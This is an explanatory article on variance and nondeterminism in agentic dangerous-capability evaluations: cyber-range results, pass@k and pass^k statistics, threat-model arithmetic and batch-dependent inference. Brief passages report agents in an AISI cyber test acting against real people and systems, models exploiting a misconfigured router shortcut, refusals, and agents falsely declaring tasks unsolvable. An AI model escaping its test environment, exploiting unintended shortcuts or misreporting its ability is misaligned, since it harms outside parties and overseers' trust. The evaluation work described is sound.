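# Run-to-run variance and nondeterminism in agentic dangerous-capability evaluations

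## What these tests are and what it means to repeat one

An agentic dangerous-capability evaluation gives an AI system a long practical task and software tools to carry it out, to find out whether the system could cause serious harm. A common task is to break into a simulated company network. AI developers and government institutes run these tests, often before a model's release, to help them decide what safeguards the model needs. But the same system can finish a task on one try and stall halfway through on the next. Its success rate also depends on the software around it, its instructions and how much computing the evaluator lets it use.

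### The parts of a test

On its own, a language model only reads and produces text. To turn it into an agent, the evaluator adds a *scaffold*, a program that gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and repeats the cycle until the work stops. The commands go through *tools*, typically a command-line shell and a Python interpreter. They run inside a *sandbox*, a set of virtual machines that the evaluator tries to isolate from the outside world.

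A *task* is one problem and a rule for deciding whether the agent solved it, and the *grader* is the person or program that applies the rule. In capture-the-flag tasks, which come from security competitions, the grader checks whether the agent has found a hidden string, the flag. A *suite* is the set of tasks in one evaluation. An *attempt* is one try by the agent at one task, from a fresh start to a score. A *run* is one pass through the whole suite with one attempt per task, although evaluators often use "run" for a single attempt. The headline score is usually the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over the tasks.

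Developers use that score to help decide whether a model has reached a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous capability at which they require extra safeguards or other action. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI placed its model GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyber capability, which requires additional safeguards before release. The measures in OpenAI's *path to astra* include further training to refuse forbidden requests. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to talk it into fulfilling such requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

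### One attempt, from start to score

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks known as cyber ranges. Its hardest so far is Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional research company. Before each attempt, the evaluator restores the range to its starting state and sets a *token budget*, which limits how much text, counted in word fragments, the agent may process or produce. The scaffold then sends the opening instruction. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the agent starts on a machine with Kali Linux, an operating system stocked with security tools. The agent can reach the network but has no login credentials for it. It must recover the password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) of the chief administrator account in the research part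 of the network.

The model answers with some reasoning and a command, such as a scan for machines that respond. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which writes its next command. If the conversation grows too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold can replace the older part with a summary that the model writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) set this to happen at 130,000 tokens. The cycle ends when the agent reaches the objective, uses up the budget or stops trying.

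The median attempt by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens. The evaluator keeps a transcript of each attempt, which contains the instruction, the agent's comments, the tool calls and what the tools returned. The sequence of the agent's outputs and the responses to them is the attempt's *trajectory*. Each command depends on everything before it, so a different choice in the first hour, such as which machine to probe, changes what the model reads for the rest of the attempt. This is one reason two attempts that start identically can end hours apart or with opposite scores.

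### "The Last Ones"

An older and easier AISI range, "The Last Ones", shows how repetition affects a score. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the network as having 4 subnets and roughly 20 machines. The range's designers arranged the vulnerabilities in a chain, and the agent starts with access to the network. There are no active defenders and no penalties for actions that would set off an alarm.

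In April 2026 AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. It averaged 22 steps over the ten attempts, so it finished only 30% of them but completed about 69% of the steps. The seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, a little over halfway. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

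In May AISI published a second set of results, which included a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version of the same model saved after more development). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it in 3 of 10.

Suppose a second team ran ten attempts of its own with the April checkpoint, the same range and the same scaffold. If every attempt has the same chance of success *p*, and the attempts do not influence one another, the number of successes follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly *k* successes in ten is then C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. If *p* is 30%, the team would count exactly three successes only about 27% of the time. Any count from one to five would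 be unremarkable, since that range covers 92% of cases. Two teams that each made ten attempts would report the same count less than one time in five.

Nobody knows that the true chance was 30%, though. AISI observed three successes, and quite different agents could have produced them.

| True chance per attempt | No success in ten | Exactly three | Six or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20% | 13% | 0.1% |
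| 30% | 3% | 27% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 12% | 38% |

An agent that succeeds 15% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time would each have about a one-in-eight chance of producing AISI's April result of 3 successes in 10 attempts. In its own ten attempts, the second team should expect one or two successes if the true rate is 15% and five if it is 50%, so the April result needs to be reported with an interval.

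The May result came from a newer checkpoint, so it was not a repetition of this kind. The two counts alone are weak evidence of improvement, because a model with a constant 45% chance of success per attempt would succeed three or fewer times 27% of the time and six or more times 26% of the time. AISI had other grounds for calling the newer checkpoint stronger, since it was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control equipment.

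### Repeatability and reproducibility

Measurement science has separate terms for different ways of repeating a test. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines them in its international vocabulary, the VIM, and the ISO 5725 standards supply related statistical terms. Both build on *precision*, the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements. JCGM defines *measurement repeatability* as precision under a *repeatability condition of measurement*, which means measuring the same or similar objects repeatedly over a short period with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location. *Measurement reproducibility* is precision across different locations, operators and measuring systems. JCGM adds that a specification should state, as far as is practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

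Intermediate precision lies between repeatability and reproducibility. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* defines it as precision when the procedure and location stay the same over a longer time, but operators, calibrations or equipment may change. These conditions usually apply when an institute repeats its own test six months later. For example, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute tightened its controls on internet access and introduced live monitoring after agents in a cyber evaluation had acted against real people and systems. If AISI now repeats a test that it used to run with open internet access, the conditions will be different even if the staff and task are the same.

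In an agentic test, the object of measurement is normally the model, and the scaffold, tools, sandbox, grader and budget form the measuring system. If the aim is to assess a finished product, the scaffold is part of the object too. Ten attempts by AISI in one week with one checkpoint provide evidence about repeatability, while ten by another institute on its own servers would provide evidence about reproducibility. The April and May results for Mythos Preview provide evidence about neither, because they are measurements of two different objects.

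Computing bodies have used these words differently. The Association for Computing Machinery swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" in 2020. Under its current scheme, reproducibility means that a different team obtains the result with the original team's set-up, and replicability means that a different team does so with its own. A claim that an evaluation is "reproducible" can therefore mean that an outsider reran the original code, a much weaker result than agreement between independently built tests. The measurement-science meanings suit dangerous-capability tests better because they require the evaluator to list what changed.

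### Random variation, systematic shift and error about the capability

A score can differ from the quantity that a decision-maker wants to know for three separate reasons. Let *s* be the observed share of successes and *p* the share that the agent would reach over very many attempts under the conditions actually in force. Let *p₀* be the same long-run share under the conditions that the evaluator intended, and *c* the capability in question, for instance the chance that the model could take over a real network of a given kind with competent prompting and an ample budget. Then

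*s* − *c* = (*s* − *p*) + (*p* − *p₀*) + (*p₀* − *c*).

The term *s* − *p* is random variation under fixed conditions, and it shrinks as the evaluator makes more attempts. The term *p* − *p₀* is a systematic shift that arises when something in the set-up differs from the plan or from an earlier test, and more attempts do not reduce it. The term *p₀* − *c* is the error about the capability itself, since a test that works exactly as designed may still be easier, harder or narrower than what it is meant to measure.

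Repeated attempts can give consistent results even when the test setup is faulty, as happened with the Zero Energy range. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in 12 of 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, with one more lost to an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Help Net Security reports that a faulty router setting had let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the outer hosts. All the attempts shared this advantage, so comparing them could not reveal it. More attempts would have given a more precise success rate, but for a starting position that AISI had not meant to test.

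AISI described its findings on the two Astra models as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Larger budgets or better scaffolds might raise performance, and the description is fair for an intruder who already has a foothold inside the network. It does not extend to the harder problem of getting in from outside, about which these attempts provide much less information. The range also had no security team watching it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out that the range's builders, unlike those of "The Last Ones", had planted no route for the attacker. Success there is therefore better evidence that a model can find new attack paths.

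Differences between evaluators are harder to explain. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report on the same model by the security company Irregular, found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets, whereas AISI saw the model take over a network that it also calls hardened. The targets and set-ups differed, so both findings can be correct. Random variation is unlikely to explain AISI's 11 out of 11, but readers cannot tell from the published scores alone whether the results differ because the test conditions changed or because the two organisations define "hardened" differently.

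A laboratory technician can look for systematic error by measuring an object whose value is already known. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* follows the VIM in defining measurement error as the difference between the measured value and a reference value. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have no such reference, because no one has independently established any model's true ability to attack real companies. They have to judge systematic error, the last term of the equation, by argument from the task's design and the transcripts.

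### Why the stakes differ from those of a product benchmark

A company choosing a coding assistant can use an average to see how often it works, but an assessor of dangerous capability often wants to know whether the harmful act is possible at all. A tool that fails seven times in ten is a poor product, but an attacker who can start again after each failure needs only one success. The relevant number is then closer to pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A score that is too low is also more serious than one that is too high, because a developer may release a dangerous model without the safeguards that its threshold requires, whereas an overestimate may lead it to delay or restrict a model unnecessarily.

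How much weight a single success deserves depends on the consequences of failure. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at "The Last Ones" costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and no alarm ends the exercise, so retrying is easy. In a monitored network, an intruder who makes one clumsy attempt could lose the access needed for the next. Someone also has to check that the success didn't come from a faulty grader or an unintended shortcut. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solvable by a model only if at least two of five attempts succeed, in order to exclude lucky one-offs. That rule is sensible for comparing generations of models, but applied to a danger threshold, it would discard a genuine solve in one attempt out of five, which may be exactly what the assessor is looking for.

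A failure is weaker evidence about an agent's ability than a success. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. It may also fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%, and several others tended to declare difficult tasks unsolvable. An agent can also run out of budget. Even when it visibly gets stuck, the trajectory alone does not show whether it lacked the security skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

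In April, the early Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A month later, the newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

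## Choosing what the score measures: one attempt, several attempts or every attempt

In AISI's April test of Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", three of ten attempts succeeded. An evaluator could truthfully report a score of 30% (the estimated chance that one attempt succeeds), 92% (the estimated chance that at least one of five succeeds) or less than 1% (the estimated chance that three attempts all succeed). An evaluator who chooses among these after seeing the results can make the same model look almost harmless or almost certain to break in. The evaluator therefore has to write down which quantity the score will estimate, called the *estimand*, before the first attempt.

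What the score measures also affects how to run the test. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports results at different *temperatures*, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of each word is. For one small code-writing model, the best temperature was 0.2 when each problem got a single attempt and 0.8 when it got a hundred. A higher temperature produces more varied programs, which helps when only one of the hundred has to work. An evaluator who tunes the set-up for single attempts and then reports the chance of at least one success in a hundred will probably underestimate it.

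Many evaluations are vague about what they measure, as Keller, Steed and Bergman point out in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, on the blog of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of the open questions they list for the field is how to distinguish best-case or worst-case performance from average reliability.

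### Definitions and estimators

Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of solving a task at every attempt, and the attempts are independent. *Pass@1* is then *p*. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, because (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that they all fail. *Pass^k* is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, or *p*^*k*. For a suite of tasks, the evaluator calculates the measure for each task and averages the results.

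Pass@k comes from research on code generation. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019: they generated *k* programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any program passed its tests. Chen and colleagues adopted the measure for Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, but pointed out that a score calculated in this way can vary a lot from one trial to the next. They instead made *m* attempts at each problem, with *m* at least as large as *k*, and counted the successes, *c*. Their estimator is

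pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*).

Here C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *m* attempts, and C(*m* − *c*, *k*) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The estimate is therefore the share of choices with at least one success. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for values of *k* up to 100.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k to measure reliability. In their test an agent with software tools and a set of company rules talks to a simulated customer, and the grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. A company that deploys such an agent needs it to get the same request right every time. The estimator is the share of groups that contain only successes:

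pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*).

For three successes in ten attempts, the two formulas give these values:

| *k* | Groups of *k* | Groups with only failures | Groups with only successes | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 120 | 35 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 252 | 21 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 8 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed 30% straight into 1 − (1 − *p*)^5, which gives 0.83 instead of 0.92, is biased, meaning that the average result over many repetitions of the experiment misses the true value. Suppose the true rate is 30%, so that the true pass@5 is 0.83. The group-counting estimator gives 0.50 after one success in ten attempts, 0.78 after two, 0.92 after three and 0.98 after four. Over many sets of ten attempts, its average equals the true 0.83, while the shortcut averages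 only 0.76. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the equivalent shortcut for pass^k is too high on average. With the observed three successes in ten, it gives a pass^3 of 0.027, more than three times the unbiased figure. An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single experiment, and with ten attempts it often will be.

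The pass@10 estimate is 1 because ten attempts contain only one group of ten, and that group includes the three successes. The estimate is already 1 at *k* = 8, because only seven attempts failed and any group of eight must include a success. With ten attempts, the pass@10 estimate can only be 0 or 1, and a 1 shows only that at least one attempt succeeded. An agent with a true success rate of 15% has a true pass@10 of 0.80, but an evaluator who tests it ten times will report 1 about four times in five and 0 otherwise. A useful estimate needs *m* well above *k*. If all ten attempts fail, the estimate is 0 for every *k* up to ten, but the true chance of success may still be above zero.

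### Why an average pass@1 does not determine pass@k

Published results often give only pass@1 averaged over a suite, but suites with the same average can differ widely in pass@5 and pass^5. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, its average pass@1 is 0.30, its pass@5 is 0.83 and its pass^5 is 0.002. If it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others, all three scores are 0.30 because retries don't help.

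These two suites are the extremes. The curve 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* flattens as *p* rises, so for a given average pass@1, pass@k is lower when success rates differ between tasks. An average pass@1 of 0.30 is therefore compatible with any pass@5 from 0.30 to 0.83, and real suites fall somewhere between. Chen and colleagues published three example problems that a version of Codex solved with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Applying the formula to each problem and averaging the results gives a pass@5 of 0.54, whereas applying it to the average probability of 0.36 would give 0.89.

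The choice of score can change the outcome of a comparison between models. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen-3.8-27b before and after additional training by reinforcement learning, on 507 business tasks in five areas such as retail and banking support. The training raised average pass@1 by 4 to 15 percentage points in every area. At pass@5 the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. They conclude that training mainly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already solve some of the time. If the tasks had been attacks and the attacker could retry freely, the two versions would have posed about the same threat despite their different single-attempt scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, also found wide gaps between pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5 in coding agents.

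### Matching the measure to the threat

Jarmak (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026) advises evaluators to choose the measure whose treatment of failures reflects their consequences in actual use. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, actual use is an attack, so the evaluator needs a *threat model* (a description of who attacks what and with which resources) to judge what consequences a failed attempt would have for the attacker.

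One cost is detection. Let *d* be the chance that a failed attempt raises an alarm that ends the whole campaign, and let *q* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) be the chance that an attempt fails unnoticed. An attacker who is prepared to try up to *k* times then succeeds with probability

*p* × (1 − *q*^*k*) / (1 − *q*).

This expression equals pass@k if defenders never notice a failure, and pass@1 if every failure ends the campaign. For an agent with a 30% chance per attempt and an attacker prepared to try five times, the result is 0.83 with no detection, 0.73 if defenders catch one failure in ten and 0.46 if they catch half. Even unlimited retries would barely raise the last figure. The formula assumes that defenders never stop an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, which favours the attacker. Because "The Last Ones" and Zero Energy are undefended, AISI's results on them can't be used to estimate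 *d*. Anyone who turns those results into a pass@k for a real network is assuming that failures go unnoticed.

Money and time also limit how many attempts an attacker can make. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at "The Last Ones" costs about $85, so $10,000 would pay for 117 attempts. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time would then have a 91% chance of at least one success, but an evaluator who made ten attempts with the same agent would see no success 82% of the time. Time may be the tighter limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on Zero Energy had a median length of 15.4 hours, and 117 attempts of that length in a row would take about 75 days. An attacker could run them in parallel, although attempts on a single live network would interfere with each other and make more noise.

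The value of *k* should therefore come from the attacker's budget, deadline and access. It often comes instead from the number of attempts the evaluator could run, which is unrelated to the threat. If the threat model requires a *k* larger than the number of attempts made, the group-counting estimator is undefined. A pass@117 figure based on ten attempts is an extrapolation from an imprecise estimate of *p*, and the evaluator should label it as one.

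Pass@k also assumes that the attacker can tell which attempt worked. Chen and colleagues describe it as choosing the best of *k* samples with the help of an oracle, in their case the tests that check each program. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5% with a hundred attempts when the tests were used to find a working program. Most of that gain disappeared when the researchers had to choose one of the hundred programs without running the tests. They chose the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, and this solved 44.5% of the problems.

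An intruder in a computer network can usually tell whether an attempt worked, since a stolen password either works or doesn't. Checking can take far more work in other fields. If an agent proposes a hundred laboratory procedures for making a pathogen and one is correct, someone may have to spend weeks at the bench testing each candidate before finding it. The relevant quantity is then the chance that an attacker picks a correct procedure to try, which may be much closer to pass@1 than to pass@100.

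### Arguments for and against each measure

The best argument for pass@1 is that multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of successes. If a thousand people each make one attempt at comparable targets, the expected number of successful attacks is a thousand times the average pass@1, however unevenly the successes are spread over the targets. No other choice of *k* has this property. Pass@1 is also the right measure for an attacker who gets a single chance, and the evaluator doesn't have to justify a value of *k*. However, it can understate the risk when one success would be a catastrophe. A pass@1 of 2% means a nearly negligible risk from one person making one attempt, but the attacker with $10,000 in the earlier example would probably succeed at least once.

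Pass@k takes such retries into account, so a low pass@k at a large *k* is much more reassuring than a low pass@1. The main objection is that pass@k approaches 1 as *k* grows for any task the agent can solve at all. The result of a rule such as "the model reaches the threshold if pass@k exceeds 50%" therefore depends heavily on *k*, and a developer could choose a value that gives the result it prefers.

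Grading errors also accumulate as *k* grows. If a faulty grader wrongly passes 1% of attempts, an agent with no ability will have a pass@100 of 63%. A pass@*k* score with a large *k* is credible only if someone inspects the successes and the evaluator has decided in advance how to score an agent that cheats.

Pass^k suits harms that need an unbroken series of successes, such as a fraud in which a single rejected payment alerts the bank, or an attack in which an agent has to slip past the same monitor every day. It is a poor measure of whether a model can do something once. As *k* grows, it falls towards zero for any agent that sometimes fails, and it was 0.008 at *k* = 3 for a model that had taken over a whole corporate network three times. If an attacker can retry, a developer that presented this figure as evidence of safety would mislead its readers.

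The same measure is useful for safeguards, however, because a safeguard has to hold every time. GPT-6 Astra had a refusal rate of 91.5% in OpenAI's own tests, but that average doesn't show how often the model would refuse the same request ten times in a row. If it refuses every request with that same probability, independently on each attempt, the chance of ten refusals is only 41%. If it always refuses some requests and never refuses others, repeating a request doesn't help the attacker, and the chance stays at 91.5%.

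Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound on performance and pass^k a pessimistic one, which makes sense if you want the agent to succeed. In a danger assessment, pass@k is the pessimistic figure because success indicates a dangerous capability.

### When attempts are not independent

All of these formulas assume that no attempt affects another. An agent that keeps notes between attempts breaks this assumption, since it may begin the fourth attempt with a map of the network from the first. So does a person who reads the transcript of a failure and adds a hint to the next prompt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that agents also modify state as they work through the many turns of a task. If the evaluator does not fully restore the environment, an administrator account that the agent created in one attempt may still work in the next. Leftover changes can also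 hinder the agent, for instance when wrong guesses in an earlier attempt have locked an account it needs.

Retries help more than the formula predicts if the agent learns from failure. If its chance of success rises from 30% on the first attempt to 40% on the second and 50% on the third, it will succeed at least once with probability 0.79, compared with 0.66 if the chance stays at 30%. Retries help less when attempts share a fault. Suppose a service the agent needs is broken on half of all days, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time when the service works. Pass@1 is 30% overall. The probability of at least one success in five attempts is 0.83 if each attempt is on a separate day, but 0.49 if they are all on the same day. An evaluator who makes all the attempts in one afternoon may never discover the fault.

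Milletarì and Kundu assume independent attempts and leave the dependent case to later work. If the threat model is an attacker who deliberately learns from each failure, the evaluator can treat a campaign of, say, five linked attempts as one unit with one outcome, then restore everything to its starting state and repeat the campaign. The share of successful campaigns estimates the attacker's chance of success without any assumption about how the agent learns. This method is simple but requires many attempts, up to fifty for ten campaigns.

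What counts as one attempt is partly a matter of definition, because an agent with a large token budget can abandon a failed approach and start over within the same attempt. Five attempts of 100 million tokens each use as many tokens as one attempt of 500 million, so a report of pass@5 should state the total token budget along with *k*.

### This suite or all tasks like it

A score can describe performance on the tasks in the suite or on the wider class of tasks that the suite represents. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, calls the first *benchmark accuracy*, defined as performance on a fixed set of test items. It calls the second *generalized accuracy*, defined as performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, notes that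 two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A comparison of generalized accuracy has to account for the possibility that another selection of items would have favoured the other model. Evaluators therefore need to calculate uncertainty differently for the two quantities and state which one the score refers to.

NIST illustrated the terms with question-and-answer benchmarks, but the distinction applies equally to agentic tasks, and to pass@k and pass^k as much as to pass@1. The cyber range "The Last Ones", for example, is a single task. A thousand attempts would establish a model's success rate on that network almost exactly, but would provide very little information about its success rate on a different network of 20 machines. Even with Cooling Tower included, two ranges are too few to show how widely the model's success rate varies across networks.

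Adding more ranges would help only if they resembled the networks of interest. The usual calculation for generalized accuracy treats the tasks as independent random draws from a common population. Milletarì and Kundu stress that this is a modelling assumption, which may fail when designers select tasks deliberately or build related ones, and that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Designers of cyber ranges do select deliberately, since they have no list of the world's corporate networks to sample from and tend to build what they expect to be informative about the latest models. A statement about "networks of this kind" therefore depends on an expert's judgement of similarity as well as on the statistics.

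How much this matters depends on whether the evaluator claims that a model can do something or that it cannot. To show that a model can take over some corporate network of a given type, an evaluator needs one genuine success on one realistic example, and benchmark accuracy is enough. A claim that the model cannot do so covers networks that nobody has tested, so it is a claim about the wider population. A developer that cites a low score as its reason for releasing a model with fewer safeguards is making this second claim, which is much harder to support, and often bases it on a handful of tasks.

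## Randomness in the model and the servers that run it

Part of the difference between otherwise identical attempts comes from the model and the server that runs it. The model normally picks its words partly at random. An evaluator can switch that off, but the server's arithmetic still varies with how busy the server is. A company that offers a model over the internet can also change how it runs the model without telling anyone.

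### How a model chooses each token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it calculates a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A small program known as the sampler then turns the logits into probabilities and draws one token. If token *i* has logit *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*).

Suppose an agent has just written "Let me" and only three words could follow, with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

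| Next word | Logit | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| check | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| look | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

A lower temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token. At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, remove unlikely tokens before sampling.

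The draw relies on a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting value, the *seed*. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, makes seeded draws. SGLang calculates noise from the seed, adds it to the logits and picks the token with the highest total, so the same logits and seed always give the same token. Greedy decoding is just as repeatable, but both methods depend on the server calculating the same logits every time, which ordinary servers don't always do.

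### Why temperature 0 does not give identical output

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, suppose a computer that keeps three digits has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004 rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008 rounds to 1010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, so small differences of this kind are common.

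*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) examines why the order changes. It rules out the popular explanation that the order changes because the many processor cores of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, may finish in a different order each time. A GPU that multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time. A server's calculation of the logits is also repeatable if the server receives exactly the same set of requests twice.

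A server processes requests from many users together as a *batch*, because a GPU works more efficiently that way. The set of requests in a batch varies, and its size depends on how many people are using the server at that moment. The programs that run on the GPU, known as *kernels*, divide the work according to the batch size. With a large batch, each core can add up one whole list of numbers. With a small batch, that would leave cores idle, so the kernel may split a list of 100 numbers into five groups of 20, give each group to a different core and then add the five subtotals. The new order of addition changes the rounding, which shifts the logits slightly.

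The top-ranked token usually stays on top. If the top two tokens are almost tied, however, a tiny shift can reverse their order, and the model outputs a different token. That token becomes part of the model's input, which changes the logits for every later position. Another user's request can therefore change an agent's next command even though none of that user's text reaches the agent.

In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, other users' requests may affect a response more directly. *DiFR* (2025) explains that each sub-network can have limited capacity, so which ones process a token can depend on the other texts in the batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) adds that the number and version of the GPUs can also change responses, and that the problem is especially pronounced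 in models that write out long reasoning before answering.

He measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large model with published *weights* (the numbers learned in training). He ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

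Gond and colleagues found a similar pattern with a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a server handling several requests together. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and a few matched for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

Rare token flips matter more in agentic tests because the attempts are long. Suppose rounding changes one token in 10,000. A 1,000-token answer would contain at least one change about 10% of the time, but a 100,000-token agent attempt would almost certainly contain one.

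### Making the server repeatable

Horace He's remedy is to fix the order of addition. A *batch-invariant* kernel divides each sum the same way whatever the batch size. This is hardest in attention, the step in which the model combines information from the earlier text. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier positions into four parts of 250 in one batch and into a different number of parts in another. He's version always uses pieces of 256, with the remaining 232 positions in the last piece, so the grouping doesn't depend on the load. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

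The method makes the server slower. In He's test, an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the standard version of vLLM, another open-source serving program. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the standard. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang adopted the approach. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's repeatable mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on a large set of requests. They also tested a server with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed repeatable output. Total speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second because the slower kernels applied to the whole batch.

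Gond and colleagues propose a faster method. The server generates text as usual, then recalculates a short stretch of it in a batch of fixed size, where the order of addition is always the same. It keeps the tokens that match and rewrites the text from the first mismatch. In the test with 11 requests, this gave 911 tokens per second. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed shape, so that most of the standard kernels give repeatable results without modification. An evaluator who rents a server solely for testing may not need either method, since every request then needs repeatable output and the main drawback of the simpler approach is a higher bill. In Gond and colleagues' tests, answers in the two real datasets averaged about 200 tokens, so the results are weak evidence of the speed of an agent that works for hours.

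Batch-invariant kernels solve only part of the problem, as *Vosti* (2026) points out. The serving program also splits long prompts into pieces, reuses parts of earlier calculations and eventually discards them. If it does any of this differently between attempts, the kernels may receive different inputs. An agent depends heavily on the reuse of earlier calculations because it sends its growing conversation back to the model after every command. A different type of GPU or version of the software also falls outside He's guarantee, so a second laboratory with newer chips could run the same weights with batch-invariant kernels and still get different text.

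Repeatable inference is most useful for finding faults. If two attempts with the same seed on a server with repeatable inference send identical text but receive different tool responses, the evaluator knows that the tools or the environment caused the difference. On an ordinary server, once two transcripts differ, it may be impossible to tell whether the difference began with the model's inference or with the tools or environment.

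### Sixty thousand attempts at coding tasks

The Feynman experiment shows that a model's text varies between runs, but evaluators need to know whether scores vary too. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project. The grader runs the project's automated tests to check whether the fix works.

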